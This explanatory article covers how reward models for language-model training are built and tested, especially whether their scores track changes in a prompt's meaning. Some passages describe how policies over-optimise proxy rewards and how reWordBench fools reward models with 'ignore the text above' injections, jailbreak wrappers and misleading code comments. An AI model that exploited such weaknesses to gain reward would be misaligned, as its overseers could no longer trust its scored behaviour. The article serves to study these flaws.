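# Whether reward models notice when a prompt changes meaning, and whether their scores follow

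## How a reward model scores a response to a prompt

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is for that prompt. Developers of language models train it on people's judgements, then use its scores to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model that writes them (the policy). Training a policy on these scores is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release and describes it as now one of several stages in making a model. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. They use reward models for other responses, such as advice, summaries, explanations and poems.

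Two prompts can look nearly the same and call for different answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, give a neat case, part of a test set they named Contrast Instructions. Prompt A asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, the kind that describe inks. Prompt B asks for the three in additive models, which describe coloured light. Response a names cyan, magenta and yellow; response b names red, green and blue. Each is right for one prompt and wrong for the other. Shen and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models register such differences and adapt their scores, and they called this property consistency. ("Prompt" here means the whole text that a response answers; Shen and colleagues write "instruction" for the same thing.)

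### Collecting preferences

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) remark in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that it would be onerous to list in advance every quality that matters and score a response on each. Developers instead ask people to compare responses. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that people preferred.

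*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a reward model for InstructGPT, which it built from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yielded from six pairs of responses (for four) to 36 (for nine), and there were about 33,000 training prompts. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customer had wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear to judge. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors whose rankings were not used in training 69.6% of the time.

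When preparing their data, Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicates by searching for prompts that shared a long opening. This is sensible, but it probably also discards some prompts that begin alike and then ask for different things. To score responses to those prompts correctly, a reward model would have to distinguish the prompts by what follows the shared opening.

The labels can come from people or machines. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts human feedback, which is good but expensive, with automated feedback from language models, fixed rules and software tools. When a language model produces the labels, a reward model trained on them learns to miss the same details in the prompt that the language model missed.

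### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer. As Lambert describes it, the model takes the prompt and response together as one text, and the linear layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (the last word or fragment of a word) into a single number, the score. The architecture does not separate the prompt's influence on the score from the response's.

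To get from comparisons to numbers, developers borrow a model of paired contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every contestant *i* has a positive strength *p*, and *i* beats *j* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). Write each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, let the contestants be two responses to a prompt *x*, and the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

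Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which people preferred *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>*, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The colour prompts will do for a worked example. The scores below are invented; no actual reward model produced them.

| | Response a (cyan, magenta, yellow) | Response b (red, green, blue) |
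|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (subtractive) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Prompt B (additive) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Under prompt B, people prefer b. The model scores b 2.0 higher than a, so it gives people's preference a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Under prompt A, people prefer a, but the model scores a 0.5 lower than b. It gives people's preference a probability of only 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus this probability, so the push is about five times stronger for the pair the model gets wrong.

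Adding 10 to both scores under prompt A leaves their difference at 0.5 and the loss at 0.97. As Hasanaliyev and colleagues note, training on such pairs therefore allows the reward model to add an arbitrary value to every score for a given prompt. This value, which depends only on the prompt and is the same for all responses to it, is the prompt offset. Ouyang and colleagues corrected for it roughly by shifting all scores by one constant before reinforcement learning, so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. This shift doesn't remove differences in offset between prompts.

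The loss also never compares a score under prompt A with a score under prompt B, which matters for the colour prompts. If a dataset contains no look-alike prompts with opposite labels, and the preferred responses share a trait such as length or politeness, a network can reach a low loss on much of the data by using the response and almost ignoring the prompt.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques, and that developers also fine-tune policies on the highest-scoring responses, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt.

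Suppose, again with invented figures, that a policy given prompt A writes the right answer, a, 80% of the time and the wrong answer, b, 20% of the time. The reward model in the table scores b higher, so best-of-*n* returns b whenever at least one sample is b. That happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% of the time with sixteen. The average score of the chosen response also rises with the number of samples.

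A prompt offset, meaning a shift in score that depends only on the prompt, leaves every within-prompt ranking and best-of-*n* choice unchanged, since every candidate answers the same prompt. But it can change which responses are selected when someone pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top scorers, for example to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state this general rule in *Poolwise*. Lambert works through a table of five prompts with four responses each. Picking the best response per prompt keeps one for every prompt, whereas picking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.2 to every score for the fifth prompt doesn't change the per-prompt picks, but it brings that prompt's best response into the overall list.

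Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes a response, receives the score, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left alone, this would carry the policy as far as the scores could take it, so developers subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

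Here π is the policy in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, which stays frozen. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π<sub>ref</sub>'s, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. The best policy under this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds its method from this formula.

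In the colour example, with the same 80–20 start under prompt A, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer, b, a probability of 29% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.25 and 97% at β = 0.1. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts towards b, but the score difference sets the direction of the drift, and no value of β reverses it. A prompt offset again has no effect, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which rescaling removes.

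Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to restrain over-optimisation, which means pushing a policy so far towards a reward model's scores that true quality stops rising and then falls. This can happen because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure how far the policy is pushed in KL divergence and place over-optimisation beyond a certain KL budget. It is doubtful how much the penalty helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model as the stand-in for true quality. In its experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

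### Judges that write, and policies that double as reward models

The reward models discussed so far are scalar, meaning that they output a number. Some papers, including *RRC* (2026), call them discriminative. Generative reward models write a judgement in words before giving a verdict. Some are general-purpose language models prompted to compare two responses, with no special training. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes these from models trained to judge, arguing that untrained judges follow no structured procedure and are prone to stylistic shortcuts.

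*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a trained judge that reads a prompt and exactly two responses, writes out its reasoning about accuracy, helpfulness and fidelity to the instruction, and picks a winner, with no ties allowed. The judge was trained by reinforcement learning on roughly 420,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for picking the right response and −1 otherwise. To choose the best of *n* responses, it runs a knockout tournament of *n* − 1 comparisons. When training another model by reinforcement learning requires a score for each response, the judge compares each response with the others, and the wins and losses are converted into Elo ratings. These ratings are relative to the other responses to the same prompt, so they can't be compared across prompts.

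Scalar models and reasoning judges each do better on some tasks. On RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork series scored 94.3%, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 91.2%. When the task was to pick a correct answer from 32 candidates on difficult knowledge and mathematics questions, the judge averaged 77.4% and the scalar model 55.8%. Some of that gap may come from the judge's training data, much of which consisted of questions with checkable answers. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes scalar models as efficient but reliant on superficial cues that fail on unfamiliar tasks, and written judgements as more robust on hard tasks but less convenient as numerical scores.

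Implicit reward models do without a separate network. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the reward stands on one side:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term comes from the rescaling and depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss then contains only the policy and its starting model, so one can train the policy directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The trained policy can also serve as a reward model, which gives a response a high score if training made it more probable. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes this score by summing the change in log-probability over the response's tokens. Wu classifies DPO as a method without a reward model, whereas *Enhancing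 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, treats implicit reward models as a separate class.

### Taking a score apart

In the invented table for the colour prompts, response b outscores response a under both prompts, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer red, green and blue to either question. The reward model still takes the prompt into account, because both scores move in the right direction between prompt A and prompt B. Response a loses a full point, and response b gains half a point.

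We can separate the two facts by comparing row and column means with the mean of all four scores, 2.125. The prompt offset is a row's mean minus this overall mean, and the response-only part is a column's mean minus the overall mean. The matching part is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall mean and both of these parts, and it depends on how the response fits the prompt.

| Pair | Score | Grand mean | Prompt offset | Response-only part | Matching part |
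|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a | 2.0 | 2.125 | +0.125 | −0.625 | +0.375 |
| A with b | 2.5 | 2.125 | +0.125 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| B with a | 1.0 | 2.125 | −0.125 | −0.625 | −0.375 |
| B with b | 3.0 | 2.125 | −0.125 | +0.625 | +0.375 |

The matching part is positive for both correct pairings and negative for both wrong ones, but it is too small to put response a ahead under prompt A. The response-only parts give response b an advantage of 1.25 whatever the prompt. Under prompt A, the matching parts give response a an advantage of 0.75, so response b still leads by 0.5. Under prompt B, the matching parts give response b a further 0.75, so it leads by 2.0. A scalar reward model might produce numbers like these if, for example, red, green and blue had won most of the comparisons about colour in its training data.

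The split depends on which responses and prompts are in the table. Adding a third response, a bare refusal that scores −1 under either prompt, moves the response-only part of a from −0.625 to about +0.42, because a is now compared with a worse response. The gap of 1.25 between a and b stays the same, but adding a third prompt could change it. A clear and grammatical reply deserves some credit under most prompts, so a response-only part is not in itself a defect. The problem in the colour table is that this part is too large relative to the part that depends on the prompt.

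Shen and colleagues' two prompts happen to differ by two kinds of edit. Prompt A opens with "What are" and prompt B with "What're". Swapping these is a paraphrase, which alters the wording but not what is being asked. Swapping "subtractive" for "additive" is a change of meaning, which alters what is being asked, however few words it changes. There are three competing views of how a consistent reward model should respond to such edits. The first is that each response should score highest with its own prompt, so that a beats b under A and also scores higher under A than under B. The second is that a score should change when the prompt's meaning changes and stay the same under a paraphrase. The third is that only comparisons between responses to the same prompt count, and that no one should draw conclusions from how a response's score changes between prompts.

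## The view that each response should score highest with its own prompt

People judge two responses as answers to a particular prompt, so their preference between the two colour answers reverses when the question changes. Shen and colleagues base their view of consistency on this. If a reward model scores the same answer higher under either question, it has not learned the preference people expressed, even when its ranking matches their label. It has learned something else that tends to correlate with the label in the training data.

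Their opening example is simpler than the one about colours. One prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks what ROM stands for. "Read-Only Memory" is short and grammatical, and it correctly expands ROM, but it is the wrong answer to the question about RAM. Nothing in the response itself makes it the worse answer, so a reward model can reliably rank the two answers only by reading the prompt closely enough to notice a one-letter difference.

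This standard is modest because it specifies only which of two scores should be higher, not how high either should be or how far apart they should be. It also depends very little on taste. People disagree about tone and length, but hardly anyone would accept the expansion of ROM as an answer about RAM. If a reward model fails on such clear cases, its developer has little reason to trust it on subtle ones.

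### Contrast sets

Shen and colleagues' test derives from contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed for language tasks in general in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Sihao Chen and Daniel Khashabi worked on both papers. Researchers usually split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part. Accidental patterns in how people wrote the data then appear in both parts, and a model can do well on the test by exploiting them. In SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur where the answer is yes, so a model that answers no whenever it sees one of them will usually be right.

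Gardner and colleagues' remedy is to have an expert change a test item slightly, so that the right answer changes too. In one of their examples, a sentence describes two chow dogs face to face in a photograph. Changing the dogs to cats, or two to three, makes the sentence false. Because the edit is small, the new item keeps most of the original's quirks but has a different answer. A contrast set around an item *x* is a sample of inputs *x′* within some small distance of *x*, usually chosen so that their right answers differ from that of *x*. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right.

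They did this for ten datasets, and the models they tested, most of which were at or near the state of the art, scored lower on the edited items in all ten. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it got every item in a set right only 39.0% of the time. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The edited items were not simply harder, because when the researchers tested themselves on items that others had written, they scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, however, one of the four datasets they tried, their score fell by 6.8 points.

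Gardner and colleagues give an example that resembles the problem with reward models. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard collection of English sentences got both members of such pairs right only 17.3% of the time. Tossing a coin for each sentence would get both right 25% of the time. They concluded that the parser consistently favoured one word or the other and hardly took account of what came after "with". A reward model that consistently favoured one of two responses, whatever the prompt, would make the same kind of mistake.

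A contrast set can expose a shortcut but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write out every near neighbour of an item. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a reward model uses a shortcut than a high score is that it doesn't.

### Building Contrast Instructions

Applying the idea to preferences requires two similar prompts and two responses whose ranking reverses from one prompt to the other. Gardner and colleagues wanted experts to write the edits by hand. They argued that automatic methods for changing the right answer are hard to devise because most require a model that can already do the task. Shen and colleagues avoided editing altogether by searching existing data for similar prompts that already had answers.

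They started from the test portions of four datasets in which people had ranked responses. StackExchange consists of questions and answers, WMT of translations, RealSumm of summaries of news articles, and Twitter of paraphrases of tweets. A prompt in these datasets includes the text to work on, such as the article or the German sentence, as well as the task. Shen and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector with SimCSE, a model that places sentences of similar meaning close together. They then paired prompts from the same dataset whose vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The lower limit keeps the prompts alike, and the upper limit is there to exclude prompts that ask for the same thing. (An appendix gives the range as "e.g., [0.8, 0.9]", so it may have varied.)

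Each item consists of two prompts, A and B, and the responses that people preferred for them, a and b. In one WMT item, the first German sentence reports that at least 410 people died in a tsunami after an earthquake in Indonesia, and the second reports that the earthquake in Central Sulawesi killed 410. Each English translation is accurate for its own sentence and wrong for the other, although both share the number, the disaster and the country.

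The procedure needs no new labels, so anyone can run it on any preference dataset. But this also means nobody has compared a with b under prompt A, so the benchmark's answer key depends on the assumption that the preferred response to a prompt is better for that prompt than the preferred response to a neighbouring one.

### Two measures of consistency

Response consistency fixes the prompt and compares responses. With *N* items, and with **1**[·] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, it is

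$$C_{\mathrm{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(A_i,a_i) > r(A_i,b_i)\big].$$

Instruction consistency fixes the response and compares prompts:

$$C_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(A_i,a_i) > r(B_i,a_i)\big].$$

In the invented colour table, the reward model fails on response consistency because response a scored 2.0 under prompt A and response b scored 2.5. It passes if the two prompts swap roles, because response b scored 3.0 under prompt B and response a scored 1.0. It passes on instruction consistency with either assignment of roles, because response a scored higher under A (2.0) than under B (1.0), and response b scored higher under B (3.0) than under A (2.5).

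Splitting the score into parts explains the difference. When the prompt is fixed, the response-only parts can outweigh the matching parts, as they do under prompt A. When the response is fixed, the response-only part cancels, leaving the gap in the offsets plus the gap in the matching parts, which for response a is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.0. A model can therefore fail on response consistency because it scores certain responses much higher regardless of the prompt, and on instruction consistency because it gives some prompts higher scores regardless of the response. Since the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain prompt offsets, a critic can object that scores under different prompts were never comparable, but that objection applies only to instruction consistency.

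A reward model that ignores the prompt gives each response one fixed score, so it ranks responses a and b the same way under both prompts. Since a should win under prompt A and b under prompt B, that ranking is right under exactly one of them. The formula counts only one prompt per item, but which prompt is called A is arbitrary, so the model's accuracy over many items is about 50%, however well it judges grammar, clarity or politeness.

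The same model would score lower on instruction consistency, at 0%, because its score for response a would be identical under both prompts and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Real networks seldom produce exact ties, because any change to the input slightly changes the output. If those changes are unrelated to whether the response fits the prompt, instruction consistency also comes out near 50%.

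Both measures ignore the size of the difference, so a reward model that scores the right pairing slightly above the wrong one gets the same credit as one that scores it far above. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure the size by rescoring each response under wrong prompts and expressing the drop in standard deviations of the original scores.

### Scores close to chance

Shen and colleagues trained reward models separately on each dataset, starting from LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. For StackExchange, they used a checkpoint the StackLLaMA project had already published. For comparison, three of the authors judged 100 randomly chosen items without search engines or other tools and decided each item by majority vote. All figures in the table are percentages.

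| | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test accuracy, reward models | 67.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Response consistency, reward models | 50.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| Response consistency, people | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Instruction consistency, reward models | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Instruction consistency, people | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |

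Shen and colleagues report the same averages in their first version, released in September 2023, and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024. Training a single reward model on all four datasets did not help. It scored 53.0% on response consistency and 48.8% on instruction consistency. Shen and colleagues had expected response consistency to be higher, since the training loss compares responses, not prompts.

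Reward models could average 53.6% and still take some account of the prompt. Suppose that the response-only gap between the two responses is normally distributed around zero across items, and that the matching parts always give the right response the same advantage. A rate of 53.6% then corresponds to an advantage of about 0.09 standard deviations of the response-only gap, and the Twitter rate of 60.1% to about 0.26. On these assumptions, the prompt did affect the scores, but much less than differences between the responses did.

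Shen and colleagues don't report how often the reward models ranked the responses correctly under both prompts of an item, which is the measure Gardner and colleagues use. A model that guesses independently under each prompt would do so 25% of the time, and one that ignores the prompt never would. If the matching parts always favour the right response, even slightly, a model can't be wrong under both prompts, so a response consistency of 53.6% implies that it is right under both about 7% of the time. The joint count could therefore distinguish a noisy reward model from one with fixed leanings, as it did for the parser. The published averages can't distinguish them because both kinds of model come out near 50%.

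### Why ordinary preference tests miss the failure

An ordinary test set consists of preference pairs like those in training and need not include prompts that look alike. If the preferred response in three out of four pairs also reads better to someone who hasn't seen the prompt, a reward model can score 75% without using the prompt. Shen and colleagues' models scored about that. Their accuracy of 75.6% is therefore consistent with ignoring the prompt, but it doesn't show that the models did so.

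Contrast Instructions removes most of this help. People preferred each response in an item for its own prompt, so both should be reasonably well written, and general quality favours the right answer no more often than the wrong one. Shen and colleagues add that ordinary test sets contain many pairs in which one response is plainly bad. Reward models easily get these pairs right, which raises their accuracy without testing whether they can separate responses of similar quality.

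Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller reward models, which they trained from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). Ordinary test accuracy rose steadily with size, from 72.4% for GPT-2 to 75.6% for LLaMA-7B. Response consistency stayed between 51.8% and 53.6%, and instruction consistency was lowest, at 49.4%, for the largest model. Adding contrast pairs to the training data raised response consistency by more than ten points but ordinary accuracy by only one.

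### How good the pairs are

A similarity score between two prompts doesn't show how their meanings differ or whether the difference matters to the answer. The colour prompts differ by one decisive word, as they should, but the two articles in the RealSumm pair that Shen and colleagues print share little beyond a theme of lost hope. One is about a woman who lost her home when storms hit Staten Island, and the other is about a couple in Devon who had nearly given up hope of having a child. The names alone are enough to match each summary to its article, so the task doesn't require attention to small changes of meaning.

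The printed Twitter pair has the opposite defect. Both tweets report that EJ Manuel is the first quarterback taken in the draft, one chattily and the other plainly. The paraphrase written for the plain tweet would also suit the chatty one quite well. A reward model that scored it higher with the chatty tweet than with the plain one would lose a point without making much of a mistake.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran into the same difficulty when they built the LLMBar benchmark for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each of the benchmark's 419 items has an instruction, an output that follows it and an output that doesn't. For the 134 items in the Neighbor subset, they matched each prompt with the most similar prompt in the same dataset below a similarity threshold, and used that neighbour's answer as the wrong output. If the two prompts are too close,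 the neighbour's answer may be correct for both, so they checked the candidates by hand and corrected or discarded such items, a step that Contrast Instructions did not include.

Shen and colleagues checked their pairs afterwards, in an appendix to the ICLR version. People using search engines and translation tools reached 96.3% on response consistency and 96.1% on instruction consistency, while GPT-4 reached 95.5% and 96.0%. Responses can therefore nearly always be matched to their prompts, but that doesn't necessarily mean the other response is worse. Someone who knows that one of two paraphrases belongs to the chatty tweet can pick the chattier one, even if both are acceptable.

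Bad pairs probably don't explain the near-chance scores. Items with two acceptable answers would pull a good reward model's score towards 50%, but if they were common, they would probably lower scores most on Twitter, where the paraphrases are so similar. The reward models instead had their best response consistency on Twitter and their worst, 47.7%, on RealSumm, where the printed example makes clear which summary belongs to which article. The RealSumm result is so poor that it may have another cause, such as the training set-up cutting long articles short. Shen and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

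The human baseline is rough. With 100 items, the 82.8% rate has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the margin for a single dataset is wider still if the 100 items were spread over all four. The judges were among the paper's authors and knew how the items were made. People without tools also matched only 78% of the RealSumm items, which is odd given how easy the printed example is. But these problems don't come close to explaining the 29-point gap on response consistency, and the later check with tools suggests that the first round understated how well people can do.

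A more serious reason for doubt is that training gave the reward models little chance to learn relevance to the prompt. Both translations in a training pair were of the same sentence, and both summaries were of the same article, so relevance seldom separated the better response from the worse. On this account, the reward models did learn people's preferences among relevant responses, but Contrast Instructions tests them on a kind of comparison that was absent from their training. The claim that they failed to learn the preference they were trained on would then be too strong.

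How much this excuses depends on how close the two prompts are. No competent policy will summarise the Devon article when given the Staten Island one, so a reward model that can't tell those summaries apart may do no harm in use. But a policy could plausibly misread "subtractive" as "additive", or RAM as ROM, and it would then write a fluent, confident answer to the wrong prompt. The best case for Shen and colleagues' view therefore comes from close pairs like the colour prompts, but their published scores don't separate these from distant pairs like the two news stories.

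GPT-4's results on the two benchmarks suggest that a judge may be able to match responses to prompts but not do so by default. On Contrast Instructions, Shen and colleagues told it to judge by relevance, coherence and helpfulness. On Neighbor, Zeng and colleagues asked it only to pick the better output, and it was right 64.2% of the time. Adding a few general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised this to 78.7%, and their best combination of prompting methods reached 85.4%. Neighbor is also harder by design. A weaker model usually wrote the right output and a stronger model or a person wrote the wrong one, so polish favours the wrong answer, whereas in Contrast Instructions it favours neither. Zeng and colleagues then discarded the candidates that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right. Gardner and colleagues had advised against using a model in this way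 because it biases a test towards that model's particular failures, so 64.2% is a poor guide to how often GPT-4 would err on prompts taken at random.

The reward models that scored near chance all had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, came from base models released in 2023 or earlier, and were trained on one narrow task or a mixture of four. In the same paper, GPT-4 matched prompts and responses about 95% of the time, so the near-chance scores aren't representative of language models used as judges, even those of 2023.

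## The view that a score should change only when the meaning does

Before Shen and colleagues applied the word to reward models, researchers in language processing usually called a system consistent if it behaved the same when someone reworded its input and kept the meaning. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, cite earlier findings that translation systems, sentiment classifiers and question-answering systems all lose accuracy under such edits, and they hold reward models to the same standard. If *x̃* and *ỹ* are reworded versions of a prompt *x* and a response *y*, then a good reward model should satisfy

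$$r(\tilde x,\tilde y) \approx r(x,y).$$

Shen and colleagues test whether a reward model's score changes when the prompt's meaning changes. This older standard requires the score to stay the same if the meaning is unchanged, and Wu and colleagues call the two complementary.

If a reward model scores one phrasing of a correct answer higher than another, a policy trained on its scores will drift towards that phrasing. Wu and colleagues think reward models are especially prone to this problem. Reward models usually have small training sets, because people have to supply the labels, so they easily pick up accidental patterns of style, which optimisation then exploits. The policy can't reword the user's prompt to gain a higher score, but if the reward model's rankings depend on how the user phrased a question, training pushes the policy towards different answers to the same question.

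A score can reasonably change even when the meaning doesn't. Quotation marks around a response don't change its meaning but arguably make it worse to read, so a slightly lower score would be fair. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly check whether the reward model still ranks the two responses in a preference pair correctly after they edit the whole pair.

### What reWordBench edits, and how much accuracy is lost

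reWordBench takes items from RewardBench and edits them in 28 ways. Fifteen of the edits change both the prompt and the responses. They include paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, typing errors and the deletion of a word. Five change only the responses, for example by adding comments to computer code. The other eight change only the prompt. Two put it into a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, with an explanation of the cipher. Two quote the preferred response inside the prompt and add an instruction to ignore it. Four wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, a text meant to talk a language model out of refusing.

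Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models, seven scalar and three generative, that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of them before and after some of the edits. Each model's starting accuracy varies from edit to edit because not every edit applies to every item.

| Edit | What it changes | Skywork 8B (scalar) | InternLM2 20B (scalar) | Skywork 70B (generative) |
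|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | Both | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | Both | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | Both | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Prompt in a 13-letter cipher | Prompt | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
| Preferred response quoted, "ignore the text above" | Prompt | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | Responses | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
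| Misleading comments in code | Responses | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The last row best supports the older standard. Wu and colleagues wrote "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. Comments don't affect what a program does, yet most of the ten models then preferred the wrong program more often than the right one.

The paraphrase losses are harder to interpret because Llama 3 70B rewrote the prompt and the responses, and a rewrite can repair the flaw that made one response worse or drop the detail that made the other better. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of these edits by hand. Another of their edits, which turns text into speech and back, changed "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer answers a question about two animals. Some of the accuracy was therefore probably lost because the reward models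 responded correctly to a real change in meaning.

None of the eight prompt-only edits is an ordinary paraphrase, so reWordBench provides little evidence about what happens when a user rephrases a question. A reward model that can't rank responses to an enciphered prompt has failed to read it, as most people would. But the cipher result does show that all ten models made some use of the prompt. The responses stayed the same, so a model that ignored the prompt would have kept all its rankings, yet all ten lost accuracy under the 13-letter cipher. One scalar model with eight billion parameters fell from 92% to 28%, far below chance. The edit that quotes the preferred response is also debatable, because a response that repeats text the user said to ignore can look like disobedience, and a lower score for it isn't clearly a mistake.

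The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently. They trained on responses that carry a human rating *s*, had Llama 3 write a paraphrase *ỹ* of each response, and minimised

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where α sets the weight of the penalty. On RewardBench's Chat Hard items, which are conversations with subtle differences, the edits cost an ordinary reward model 16.6 points of accuracy and the penalised one 8.7. Slightly less than half of that improvement came from better performance on the edited items, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The rest came from worse performance on the original items, where it fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety items, accuracy fell on both the edited and the original versions, though the gap between them narrowed.

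The penalised model was still more useful for picking responses. Wu and colleagues used each model to choose the best of 64 samples, and also fine-tuned a policy on responses chosen this way. With Llama 3 as the judge, the penalised model's results won up to 59% of comparisons, and the advantage held among responses of nearly equal length. The penalty applies only to the wording of responses. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing prompts, but this did worse in preliminary experiments. They give no reason, but one possibility is that a network can avoid such a penalty by relying less on the prompt.

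### Rewording the judge's own instructions

A generative judge reads the prompt, the response and instructions that tell it what to judge. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded those instructions without changing the user's prompt. For example, the judge assesses whether a response is understandable under one version, and whether it is clear and easy to comprehend under another. They tested an original instruction and four rewordings for each kind of judgement, using five language models as judges on 12 datasets, for 825 combinations in all.

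Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Judges that received the same instruction five times agreed with themselves at 0.89. Ten people hired to rate responses under the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges' agreement across rewordings averaged 0.40 in the main results table, though the running text gives 0.24. Their agreement was highest, at 0.69, on whether an answer is faithful to the evidence supplied, and lowest, at 0.26, on the overall quality of a dialogue.

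The rewordings weren't perfect equivalents. Three annotators gave pairs of instructions an average of 76 out of 100 for how closely they asked for the same task. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the task, but people's judgments varied much less across the same wordings. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several wordings. Doing this selectively recovered 86% of the benefit of using all five, at about twice the cost of a single verdict.

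This sensitivity to wording is a problem for anyone who relies on one carefully written instruction, and some reported gains from better judging instructions may be partly luck. But it doesn't bear directly on whether a judge detects a change in the user's prompt. A judge's scores could shift erratically when its instructions say "easy to comprehend" instead of "understandable", and the judge could still distinguish RAM from ROM in a prompt every time. Scalar reward models usually have no judging instructions to reword.

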